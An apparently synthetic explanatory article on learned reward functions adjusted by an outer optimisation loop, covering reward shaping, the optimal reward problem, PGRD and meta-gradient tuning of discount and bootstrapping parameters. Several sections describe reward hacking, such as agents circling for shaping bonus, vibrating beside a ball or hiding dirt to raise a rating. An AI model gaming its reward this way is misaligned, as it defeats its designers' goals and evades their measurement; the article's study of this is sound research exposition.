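# Learned reward functions adapted by an outer optimisation loop: how they work and how stable they are

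## Two learning loops, and three tests for a learned reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to increase a numerical signal called the reward. In most systems, a designer writes the reward once and keeps it fixed while the agent trains. Some systems add a second, slower learning process that adjusts the reward. This process lets an agent learn from a reward, measures how well the agent then performs, and changes the reward accordingly. Researchers have worked on such systems since at least 2009. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton suggested that a loop like this, with user feedback correcting the reward, could help keep future agents safe.

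### The inner loop

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. At any moment the robot is in some state (where it stands, which rooms are still dirty) and takes an action, such as driving to the next room or switching on the vacuum. Its policy, written π_θ, is the rule it uses to choose actions. θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the rule, usually the weights of a neural network.

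Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. If it cleans the attic and the kitchen, its total reward, called the return, is 4. Most systems discount later rewards, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at time t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The average return a policy earns over many runs is its value, J(θ).

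A common way to raise that value is the policy gradient, a formula for the direction in which to move the numbers in θ. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, give its basic form:

∇J(θ) = E[ Gₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at time t, Gₜ is the return from that moment on, and π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of that action in that state under the policy. ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ, and E is an average over many runs. The agent acts, records the return that followed, and makes each action it took more probable in proportion to that return. If the robot's return was 4 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, the update reinforces Monday's choices four times as strongly as Tuesday's. Probabilities have to add up to one, so over many evenings the better choices become more probable and the worse ones less probable.

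This ordinary learning process is the inner loop, and the agent going through it is the inner learner.

### The outer loop

There are good reasons to train an agent on something other than the quantity its designer cares about. One is that this quantity may provide little feedback. If the robot's owner cares about how the house looks at the end of the week, the robot gets one number for thousands of actions. Another reason is the agent's own limits. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent short of memory, computing power or data will often fail to find the best policy for its task, and that a different reward may lead it to a better policy than the task's own reward would. A robot that forgets where it has been might clean more of the house if it earned a small bonus for entering a room it had not visited lately, even though nobody wants room visits for their own sake.

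The reward that defines the task is the task reward; many papers call it extrinsic. The reward that the outer loop produces is the learned reward, or intrinsic reward in many papers. Some systems train the policy on the learned reward alone and others on the sum of the two. The adjustable numbers in the learned reward, written η, are the meta-parameters. The outer loop then has this problem to solve:

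choose η to maximise J(θ*(η))

where θ*(η) is the policy that the inner learner reaches when it trains under the reward with parameters η. From here on J is the outer objective, the quantity by which the outer loop judges the result: a game score, a number of wins, a user's rating. The meta-parameters do not appear in J directly. They affect it only through the policy they bring about, and this is why the problem is called bi-level: each evaluation of the outer problem contains a whole learning problem.

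*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to train simulated robots to keep working when masses, friction or gravity change. The inner learner trained in one standard environment. Its reward was the task reward plus a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings and motor commands. The weights, η, were each held between −5 and 5. The outer objective was the average task score in 25 environments with altered physics, and the outer loop received only the scores from those environments. In each of up to 100 rounds, it drew 60 candidate sets of weights, trained a policy on each for 81,920 steps, and moved its search towards the sets whose policies scored well. On a one-legged hopping robot, the average score in 100 further, unseen environments was 1,674, compared with 622 for ordinary training.

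A full search for that gain takes about 490 million steps of inner training, against 30 million for the ordinary agent. Because the procedure also keeps the best of 60 policies in every round, Usaratniwart and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the reward and how much from this selection. They propose a control that uses the same selection but leaves the reward unmodified.

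The symbol θ*(η) is an idealisation. Training a policy to the end for every candidate would take too much compute, so the system starts each run from the best policy of the previous round and stops it early. A candidate's score therefore depends on the starting policy as well as on the reward. Even with unlimited training, θ*(η) would not be uniquely defined, because several policies may earn the same maximal learned reward and differ widely in J. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) therefore defines θ*(η) as one particular choice among the optimal policies. Some outer loops, including this system's, try candidates and compare their scores, while others compute a meta-gradient, the derivative of J with respect to η through the inner learner's updates.

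### When extra reward is harmless

Adding reward to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it is older than any outer loop. It can go badly wrong, as a small bicycle example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) shows. Every move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the bicycle can gain 1 each time it goes forward and back, forever, and the goal is no longer worth reaching. Something very similar happened in a published 1998 experiment, where a simulated cyclist rode in circles around its starting point.

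Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of extra reward that avoids this. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for every move from s to a new state s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Under the theorem, a policy is optimal with this addition if and only if it is optimal without it. For the bicycle, let the potential rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. A move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now loses 3, so going forward and back again gives a total reward of −2, as it did without the bonus.

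In the proof, the potential of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once along any path, so only the starting state's potential remains. The long-run value of taking action a in state s changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted term is the same for every action, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. (Where episodes stop after a limited time, the potential at the last step has to be zero, or the agent can gain extra reward from where it ends up.) Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best, unless it only rescales the original reward.

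Most learned rewards have no such guarantee. A neural network that turns a state and an action into a number is not necessarily a difference of potentials, and an outer loop that searches only for a higher J does not require it to be one. Many learned rewards also change during training or depend on the agent's history, whereas the 1999 theorem concerns a fixed function of the state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the theorem for potentials that depend on the whole course of training, and gives a method for converting many existing rewards into that form. A converted reward can make learning faster, but it can no longer change which policy is optimal, and that change may be what helps an agent with limits.

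### Reward hacking

A proxy reward stands in for what the designer wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve that goal, or that harm it. The cyclist is one example. Forbes and colleagues recount another, in which a football-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Take two reward functions, with values J₁ and J₂, and a set of policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

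J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy is an improvement under one reward and a loss under the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

In the house example, suppose that cleaning each of the three rooms has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might always clean the kitchen and clean the attic half the time, while another cleans only the attic, 60% of the time. The proxy ranks the second policy higher, at 0.6 to 0.5, although the first has the higher true value, at 1.5 to 0.6.

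Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, so a reward ranks policies by how far they lie in one direction in the space of visit counts. If two rewards have even slightly different directions, they will rank some pair of neighbouring policies in opposite order.

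Nearly every proxy is hackable under this definition, which may be too strict, as the paper proposing it acknowledges. The definition treats the two rewards symmetrically, although a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is much less worrying than the reverse. A hackable proxy also need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a looser definition. It requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, as average speed correlates with short journeys in ordinary traffic. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a policy with less true reward than the base policy. Researchers now study the problem mostly in language models, where *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes it partly to compressing complicated human values into a much simpler signal.

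### Readability, stability and exploitation

Three properties decide how far people can rely on a reward that a second loop keeps changing, and each of them allows a check.

A reward is readable if a person can predict from it what behaviour it favours. The test is to show someone the reward before the agent trains, ask what the agent will do, and compare the answer with what it does. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) lists interpretability as a desirable property of a reward, along with leaving the best policy unchanged and being informative for the learner. A reward can be short enough to print and still fail this test. The method of Usaratniwart and colleagues produces a short list of weights, and a reader can see that a given motor command earns a bonus but may be unable to predict what gait the whole list will produce.

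The two loops are stable together if continued training does not cause oscillation or collapse. To test this, researchers can run both loops well past the point where performance first looks good and track the outer objective and the meta-parameters. There are two reasons to expect instability. First, an inner learner usually estimates the long-run value of states, and Forbes and colleagues note that when the reward shifts over time, there may be no fixed set of values for those estimates to converge to. Second, the outer loop judges each reward from a few noisy runs of a learner that is itself changing. Usaratniwart and colleagues saw a mild form of this second problem, in which noise in the scores scrambled the ranking of the candidates and the outer search did not fully converge, although the agents' performance still improved.

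A learned reward resists exploitation if raising it also raises the outer objective. This test applies to the sequence of policies that training actually passes through, because almost every learned reward would fail a test of hackability in the strict sense. Plotting the learned reward and the outer objective over the same run shows whether they diverge. They can diverge late and suddenly. For example, Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true and proxy rewards rose together for a while before the true reward collapsed and the proxy kept rising.

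Exploitation can happen at two levels, and the outer loop protects against it at only one. Suppose the outer objective is the owner's weekly rating of the house, and the learned reward function rewards the robot for each minute of vacuuming. The robot learns to vacuum a clean hallway all day. It collects more learned reward while the owner's rating falls, which gives the outer loop the evidence it needs to lower the reward for vacuuming. The outer loop can detect this exploitation of the learned reward if the damage affects the rating before the outer loop evaluates the reward function.

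Now suppose the robot learns to push the dirt under the sofa. The house looks clean, so the rating rises. Here the robot exploits the outer objective, which is itself a proxy for a clean house. The outer loop can't detect this because it uses only the rating, and it will strengthen whatever part of the learned reward led to the trick. Only a measurement from outside both loops can expose the problem, and that measurement can't rely on the same score. The 100 unseen environments in Usaratniwart and colleagues' experiment could show whether a reward merely suited the 25 environments used to choose it, but not whether the task score was faulty, because the final test used the same score.

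## Rewards found by search: the optimal reward problem

Standard reinforcement learning theory takes the reward as given, but animals have rewards that no designer wrote. Sugar tastes good and thirst is unpleasant because evolution favoured ancestors who felt that way. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) turned this observation into the problem of searching for the reward that makes a given agent score best on a measure of fitness across a set of environments.

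David Ackley and Michael Littman built a forerunner in 1991. Their simulated animals lived among plants they could eat and carnivores they had to avoid, and each inherited two neural networks. An evaluation network, fixed for life, scored every situation. An action network chose what to do, and the animal learned by strengthening actions that led to better-scored situations. Animals that survived long enough had offspring with slightly mutated networks, so evolution served as the outer loop.

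Some of the evaluations became less accurate over the generations. The inherited action network evolved to evade carnivores, so newborn animals no longer had to learn to do it. A wrong evaluation of carnivores then did an animal almost no harm, and selection stopped removing the mutations that caused it. Ackley and Littman described the good action network as shielding the bad evaluations from selection. An outer loop keeps a reward accurate only while the score depends on it. If these animals had needed to learn about carnivores again, their evaluations would have misled them.

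Singh and colleagues wanted a general definition that did not depend on evolution or any other particular search method. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it as a formula:

r* = arg max over r of E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the history of one agent's lifetime as it learns with reward r in a randomly drawn environment, F is the fitness of that history, and E averages over environments and chance. Fitness, the outer objective, covers the whole lifetime, including the early part when the agent still performs poorly. A reward that makes the agent learn quickly can therefore score higher than one that would eventually lead to a better policy. The search always includes the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent exactly when its fitness rises, so the best reward cannot do worse than that one. The experiments tested whether it does better.

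### The hungry and thirsty agent

In the main 2009 experiment, an agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and these corners change between lifetimes. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and fitness rises by one for each step without hunger. Drinking does not directly raise fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. To eat often, the agent has to keep walking between the two corners.

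The inner learner was Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for each action a in each state s. After every step it corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The bracket contains the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action b in the next state s′. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

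The reward could depend only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers defined it. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of values between −1 and 1, with lifetimes of 75,000 steps. This one won:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 less per step if it is not thirsty. This difference rewards the agent as soon as it drinks, although the fitness measure ignores drinking. The immediate reward probably helps because Q-learning passes value back one step at a time. Without it, the agent would get no sign that drinking was useful until it had crossed the grid and eaten, and that value would then have to pass back through many table entries.

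Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked, and 0.04 worked best. Under some other rewards, agents avoided thirst far more of the time but ate too rarely. They were exploiting the learned reward, and the search rejected those rewards because fitness fell.

The negative rewards also make the agent explore. The values in its table start near zero, so when every hungry step gives a small negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't. Among the reward functions that rewarded eating and gave exactly zero otherwise, even the best did very poorly, presumably because it lacked this effect.

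A person could guess from the top row that the agent will go and drink. The bottom row gives a fed agent twice as much reward when it is thirsty as when it is not, which nobody would design. This may be an accident, because the agent is so rarely free of hunger that Singh and colleagues left those states out of their analysis of the thirst penalty. A search can leave odd values in a reward function where they hardly affect the score, much as evolution left bad evaluations of carnivores in Ackley and Littman's animals.

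The two loops could not destabilise each other here, because each reward stayed fixed for a lifetime and every agent started from scratch. The search needed thousands of complete lifetimes to choose four numbers.

A second experiment shows why Singh and colleagues wanted more than reward shaping. In one version, boxes that would later hold food stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 rewards penalised the agent slightly less for being hungry while opening a box than for being hungry at other times, so it practised opening boxes and was ready when food arrived. They point out that a shaping reward loses its influence as learning continues, so its effect might have faded before then.

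### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested whether a different reward can make up for an agent's limits, such as short foresight, missing memory or a crude model of its environment.

One of Singh and colleagues' environments has three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The agent cannot see a worm until it stands on the same square, and it plans with a model that treats its current observation as the full state of the environment, so it cannot use the fact that it has just checked a corridor. In lifetimes of 10,000 steps, an agent with the fitness-based reward ate about one worm, while an agent that moved at random ate about 60. The planning agent got stuck because its model kept predicting worms where it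 had found them before.

The best reward they found was

0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. With this reward it ate about 409 worms. The large second term pays the agent for doing what it has not done lately, so it keeps searching the corridors, and the reward does part of the work of the missing memory. It does not do all of it. In runs of 200,000 steps, Sorg and colleagues measured 0.0745 worms per step for this agent and 0.1153 for one that could keep track of the corridors it had checked.

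Sorg and colleagues then varied the limit directly, in a version where the worm was always visible. The agent planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and they searched for the best reward at each depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent acts randomly whatever its reward. At depth 8 or more it can foresee every worm, and no reward did better than the designer's. Better rewards helped at the depths in between, and at some of those depths they improved performance at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

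Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits needs only the designer's own reward. If it can carry out any rule for turning past experience into action, it can follow the one that best serves the designer's reward, and no other reward could improve on that. This requires the agent's knowledge to be unlimited too. An agent with endless computing power that doesn't know thirst prevents eating might still benefit from a reward for drinking, because the reward builds in that fact about its world. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels about human desires, that a creature that fully understood the world would do best to care only about its number of descendants, but one that doesn't benefits from valuing food and sex for themselves.

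If the argument is right, the best reward is fitted to one agent's weaknesses and may be wrong for a stronger agent. Suppose the corridor agent could see the worm and plan a route to it. Its reward function would still give up to 0.989 for an action it had not taken lately and only 0.147 for a worm, so the agent might get more reward by varying its moves than by going straight to the food. Sorg and colleagues did not test one agent's reward on a stronger agent. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) describes a related danger, in which a reward fitted to data has a low error on that data but still produces a poor policy, mainly because optimisation takes the agent into situations that were rare in the data.

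Some learned rewards are less closely fitted to one agent. In another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, an agent swung up a two-link robot arm using value estimates that ranged from coarse to fine. The search found roughly the same reward at every resolution, −0.1 plus the height of the arm's tip, and this reward helped at all but the coarsest. The hungry-thirsty reward would probably do little harm to a perfect planner, since only eating earns a positive reward.

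Some rewards can also lose their influence when the agent's weakness goes away. Sorg and colleagues tested agents that could not model one part of their environment correctly. In the dark-room environment two squares looked identical, and in the windy environment a fan blew the agent away from the worm. The search could combine a reward for eating, a penalty for situations where the agent's predictions had recently been wrong, and a bonus for actions it had seldom tried. The best weights for the dark room were 0.267, −0.963 and 0.047, and they made the agent walk around the room. The best weights for the windy environment were very similar, and each set worked well in the other environment. In the dark room, weights rounded to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 gave 0.0896 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for the designer's reward.

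An agent with a correct model would make few systematic errors, so its penalty would stay close to zero. The bonus also shrinks with experience, leaving essentially the designer's reward for eating. The corridor agent's bonus does not fade in this way, because there is always something the agent has not done lately.

### PGRD: gradient ascent through a planner

Exhaustive search is impractical when a reward has more than a few parameters. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis replaced it with policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), which improves the reward during a single agent lifetime. Zheng and colleagues later described PGRD as a scalable successor to the original search.

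The agent has a model of its environment and plans d steps ahead. Its reward is a weighted sum of features, such as having eaten or not having visited a square lately, and the weights are the meta-parameters η. At each step:

1. The planner computes Q(a), the most learned reward it can expect within its horizon if it starts with action a.
2. The agent picks an action with probability μ(a) proportional to exp(τQ(a)), where a larger τ makes it favour the best-looking action more strongly.
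3. It updates z, a fading record of how the weights influenced its recent choices: z ← βz + ∇ log μ(a).
4. It receives the designer's reward r and changes the weights: η ← η + αrz.

The derivative in step 3 has to pass through the planner:

∇ log μ(a) = τ [ ∇Q(a) − Σ μ(b) ∇Q(b) ]

The sum is over all actions b available to the agent. Because the reward is a weighted sum, ∇Q(a) is the expected discounted total of each feature along the planned path after a. The computer can collect these totals while it plans. If the chosen action's planned path included more unvisited squares than the alternatives did, and a worm followed, the weight on unvisited squares goes up.

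Sorg and colleagues tried PGRD in the corridors with a visible worm. Adapting the reward did not help a planner that looked six steps ahead, because that was already far enough, but it did help planners that looked fewer steps ahead. When the reward had a separate number for every combination of observation and action, all of these shallower planners approached the best possible score. When the reward used a few features based on recency, planners that looked three to five steps ahead approached that score faster, but those that looked fewer than three steps ahead never did.

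They also gave the agent a false model, in which the walls between the corridors did not exist. The reward with a separate number for every combination eventually made up for this as well, though learning took more than ten times as long. Sorg and colleagues prove that such a reward can produce any policy the agent could have had without planning, however bad its model. Take any table of scores C(o, a) for action a after observation o, and set

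R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max C(o′, a′)

where T is the model's probability of each next observation o′. A planner with unlimited depth then arrives at exactly the scores in C. This flexibility makes the reward hard to read. Its numbers may be there to cancel the planner's mistakes about walls, and a person who did not know about those mistakes could easily predict the wrong behaviour.

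Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge to a stable point, typically near a local maximum of the designer's return. The proof assumes a fixed model, step sizes that shrink over time and a term that pulls the weights towards zero. The experiments used constant step sizes, omitted that term and limited the reward to between −1 and 1. In two of the four experiments, the agent was still learning its model. PGRD is also an easy case for stability, because the planner changes the agent's behaviour as soon as the reward changes. A policy network adapts to a new reward gradually, and later gradient methods for such learners had to account for this delay.

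### People as the outer loop

Most designers still search by hand. They write a reward, train an agent, look at the result and edit the reward. Language models that write reward code now go through a similar cycle. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The same paper uses the hungry-thirsty grid to test how well trial and error works.

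They tested 5,196 rewards with Q-learning and ranked them by how many steps the agents spent without hunger. Then they changed either the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the new rankings' agreement with the original was between 0.04 and 0.12. Each reward had only ten runs per setting, so noise may account for some of the disagreement, but the largest differences held up over 1,000 more runs. With one reward, agents spent between 87,000 and 102,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, and between 5,000 and 20,000 at 0.99.

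These agents differed in only one setting, which suggests that a reward can be fitted to one learner much more narrowly than the argument about weak and strong agents implies. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. In a test of 107 rewards on four algorithms, the agreement between the algorithms' rankings of the rewards was at most 0.25. For two of the algorithms, PPO and A2C, the best reward was the task's own measure, as one would expect from Sorg and colleagues' argument if these learners can manage the task without help.

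Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to solve the task. Each had an hour to choose the four reward values, an algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents came in the top ten received a $10 bonus. Although the available algorithms could learn from the task's own measure, 97% of participants added extra reward.

To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was valid at least in the easier layouts. They retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an abandoned reward did much better than the final one on at least one algorithm. One participant abandoned a reward that gave about 138,000 steps without hunger and submitted one that gave about 1,000 with the same algorithm.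 The test did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so it shows that their final rewards transferred badly, but some may have been poor choices rather than overfitted ones.

A more basic error was just as common. For 53% of participants, the best policy under the submitted reward was not the best policy for the task in at least some layouts. Most participants had ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned rewards in that order, without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever.

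Booth and colleagues suggest that automated methods should optimise the reward together with the algorithm and its settings, rather than finding a reward first and then tuning the learner around it, as many do. The 2009 search had already partly done this by judging each reward at the learning rate and exploration rate that suited it best.

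## Meta-gradient reinforcement learning: tuning the return during training

In Booth and colleagues' experiments, the same reward produced good agents at a discount factor of 0.8 and poor ones at 0.99. Designers usually set the discount factor before training and keep it constant. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver's *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead adjusts it during training, using a derivative that shows whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the latest update.

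### Two numbers that define success

The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the cleaning robot has enough battery for one more room. It can clean the attic now for a reward of 1, or reach the kitchen ten steps later for a reward of 3. The kitchen is worth 3γ¹⁰, so the robot should choose the kitchen if γ is above about 0.9 and the attic if γ is lower. As a rough guide, an agent looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps at 0.99 and 200 at 0.995.

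A short horizon can still be useful, especially early in training, because distant rewards depend on many later actions and so are a noisy measure of the current one. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that started with γ at 0 and raised it as the agent improved.

The other number, λ, concerns the agent's own predictions. Most agents learn a value function v(s), an estimate of the return from state s onwards. An agent can use this estimate in place of rewards it has not yet received, which is known as bootstrapping. The bootstrapping parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it does so:

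gₜ = rₜ + γ [ (1 − λ) v(sₜ₊₁) + λ gₜ₊₁ ]

At λ = 0, the return is the next reward plus a discounted estimate of all later rewards, while at λ = 1 it contains only real rewards. Estimates can be wrong and real rewards are noisy, so the best λ depends on how accurate the value function is at that point in training.

### Deriving the meta-gradient

The meta-parameters η are now the pair (γ, λ). From a batch of experience τ, the inner loop changes the agent's parameters:

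θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η)

In an actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and a value function together, the part of f that trains the policy is

α (g − v(s)) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

where α is the learning rate. This is the ordinary policy gradient with the expected return subtracted, so it reinforces actions that went better than expected. Because g is a smooth function of γ and λ, so is the whole update.

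The system then scores the new parameters on a second batch τ′, with an outer objective J′(τ′, θ′, η′). Here η′ is a fixed pair of reference values for γ and λ. The adjustable η affects the score only through θ′, so the chain rule gives

∂J′/∂η = (∂J′/∂θ′) (dθ′/dη)

The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient on the second batch. The second describes how the agent's parameters would have differed under a slightly different γ or λ. It has a history, because earlier updates also used η. Differentiating the update gives

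dθ′/dη = (I + ∂f/∂θ) dθ/dη + ∂f/∂η

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix ∂f/∂θ has a row and a column for every weight in the network, so a million weights would mean a trillion entries. Xu and colleagues leave it out and keep a fading record z instead, much like the one in PGRD:

z′ = μz + ∂f/∂η

η ← η + β (∂J′/∂θ′) z′

The number μ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old updates fade, and β is the outer loop's learning rate. Fading also makes sense because the exact formula assumes that η is constant, but η keeps changing during training.

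In the Atari experiments μ was 0, so only the latest update counted. For one action in each batch, and leaving out the training of the value function, the change in γ is then proportional to

(g′ − v(s′)) × ∂g/∂γ × [ ∇ log π(a′ | s′) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where s′, a′ and g′ belong to the second batch. Suppose that in the first batch the robot drives down a hallway, which brings a reward only later. A higher γ would have given that move more credit, so ∂g/∂γ is positive. In the second batch it drives down a similar hallway. The bracket is positive, because strengthening the first choice also strengthens the second. If the second drive goes better than expected, γ rises, and if it goes worse, γ falls.

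This greedy version ignores everything that happens after one update, which introduces error into the meta-gradient. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that work on tuning within a single lifetime usually takes this approach, differentiating through one inner update, although some later systems did better with several.

The reference values η′ have to stay fixed because the outer loop could otherwise improve its score by changing how that score is calculated. In a game with only positive rewards, for example, raising γ makes every return larger even if the agent plays no better. The drawback is that a person has to choose η′, and the system then tunes γ for whatever horizon that person chose.

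Xu and colleagues first tried the method on a prediction problem with a known answer, a chain of ten steps. Odd-numbered states gave a reward of 0.1, and even-numbered states gave random rewards that averaged zero. When γ was allowed to vary by state, it became high in the odd states and low in the even ones, which removed the noise from the return. In a similar chain, λ became low where the value estimates were reliable and high where they were not.

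### The Atari experiment

The main test used 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of training on each. The baseline was IMPALA, an actor-critic system in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to one learner. The table shows the median score across the games, scaled so that random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%. Test episodes began either at a point taken from human play or after a random number of idle moves.

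| Tuned during training | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | Idle starts, 0.99 | Idle starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (IMPALA) | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

The 0.99 and 0.995 are the fixed discount factor where γ was not tuned, and the reference value γ′ where it was.

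Most of the gain came from γ. Tuning λ alone made little difference and lowered the score from idle starts. Some of the gain also came from a manual search. To find a good γ′, Xu and colleagues trained the baseline with four fixed discount factors, and its score from human starts ranged from 114.9% at 0.999 to 211.9% at 0.995. Moving the fixed value from 0.99 to 0.995 raised the score by 67.5 percentage points, and tuning γ during training added another 56.

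The method needed no extra experience, because the two batches could swap roles so that each served for both training and scoring. But it slowed the system from about 20,000 steps per second to 13,000. Population-based training, which trains many agents at once and copies the settings of the better ones, would have multiplied the computation by the size of the population, which was 24 in earlier work with IMPALA.

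Xu and colleagues published curves of γ and λ for individual games but did not draw a general pattern from them. *Agent57* (2020) gives a clearer account, using a controller that chose among several discount factors according to the returns they produced, without any meta-gradient. In Gravitar, James Bond and two other games, the agent began with low discount factors and moved to higher ones, as expected from the argument for short early horizons. In Skiing, it settled on a high value almost immediately.

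### The self-tuning actor-critic

*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to every differentiable setting in IMPALA's training objective. Besides γ and λ, its agent, STAC, tunes three weights that balance training the policy, training the value function and keeping the agent's choices random enough to explore.

A sixth setting controls how the learner corrects for outdated experience. The copies that play the game use slightly old policies, so the learner weights each action by how likely the current policy is to take it relative to the old one. Very large weights make learning noisy, so IMPALA caps them. STAC mixes capped and uncapped weights, and the outer loop adjusts the proportion α, where 1 means fully capped.

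A larger version, STACX, adds two more policies and value functions that share most of the network with the main ones. They never play, but training them helps the shared layers learn useful features. Each of the three sets has its own six settings, which makes 18. (The paper's total of 21 would match a variant that splits α in two.)

Several precautions keep the outer loop close to a sensible objective. The outer objective is IMPALA's original one with fixed settings, including γ′ = 0.995, plus a penalty on updates that change the policy a lot. A function keeps each tuned setting within bounds, and each setting starts at 99% of its reference value, so the agent initially trains on nearly the original objective.

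On the 57 Atari games, the median score rose from 243% for IMPALA to 364% for STACX. Part of this gain came from adding the extra policies, which helped even with fixed settings. Within both STAC and STACX, scores generally increased as more settings were tuned. On a set of simulated control tasks scored from 0 to 1,000, self-tuning raised the average from 217 to 389 with numerical inputs and from 108 to 202 with images. Running time increased by about 1% on one type of hardware and 25% on another.

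The main policy's γ tended to return to the reference value of 0.995, while the extra policies often settled on lower values. The proportion α stayed near 1 early in training and fell towards the end. Zahavy and colleagues caution that these changes show only that the settings adapt, and that the adaptation may not be what helps. One way to check would be to train new agents with the final values fixed from the start.

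The outer objective matters at least as much as the number of settings tuned. In *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021) tuned the same settings as STACX, but trained them to bring the policy closer to the one the agent would reach after further updates. The median score rose from about 350% to about 500% with the same data, and to about 610% when the target policy was several updates ahead.

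### What the three tests find

Meta-gradient systems that tune the return are the mildest form of adapted reward. They change how the agent adds up rewards over time, but not the task reward.

A person can plot γ and interpret a change in it. At 0.9 the robot will favour nearby rooms, and at 0.99 it will travel further for a larger reward. This prediction is coarse because γ doesn't indicate which route the robot will take. Researchers still use small sets of settings partly because they are this easy to inspect. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) tunes coefficients that balance following value estimates against imitating recorded behaviour. It uses one policy to act and another to supply the actions from which the agent learns its values. On three of the four datasets plotted, the acting policy's coefficient rose above the other's,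 so a reader can tell that the acting policy took more risk by relying more on the value estimates.

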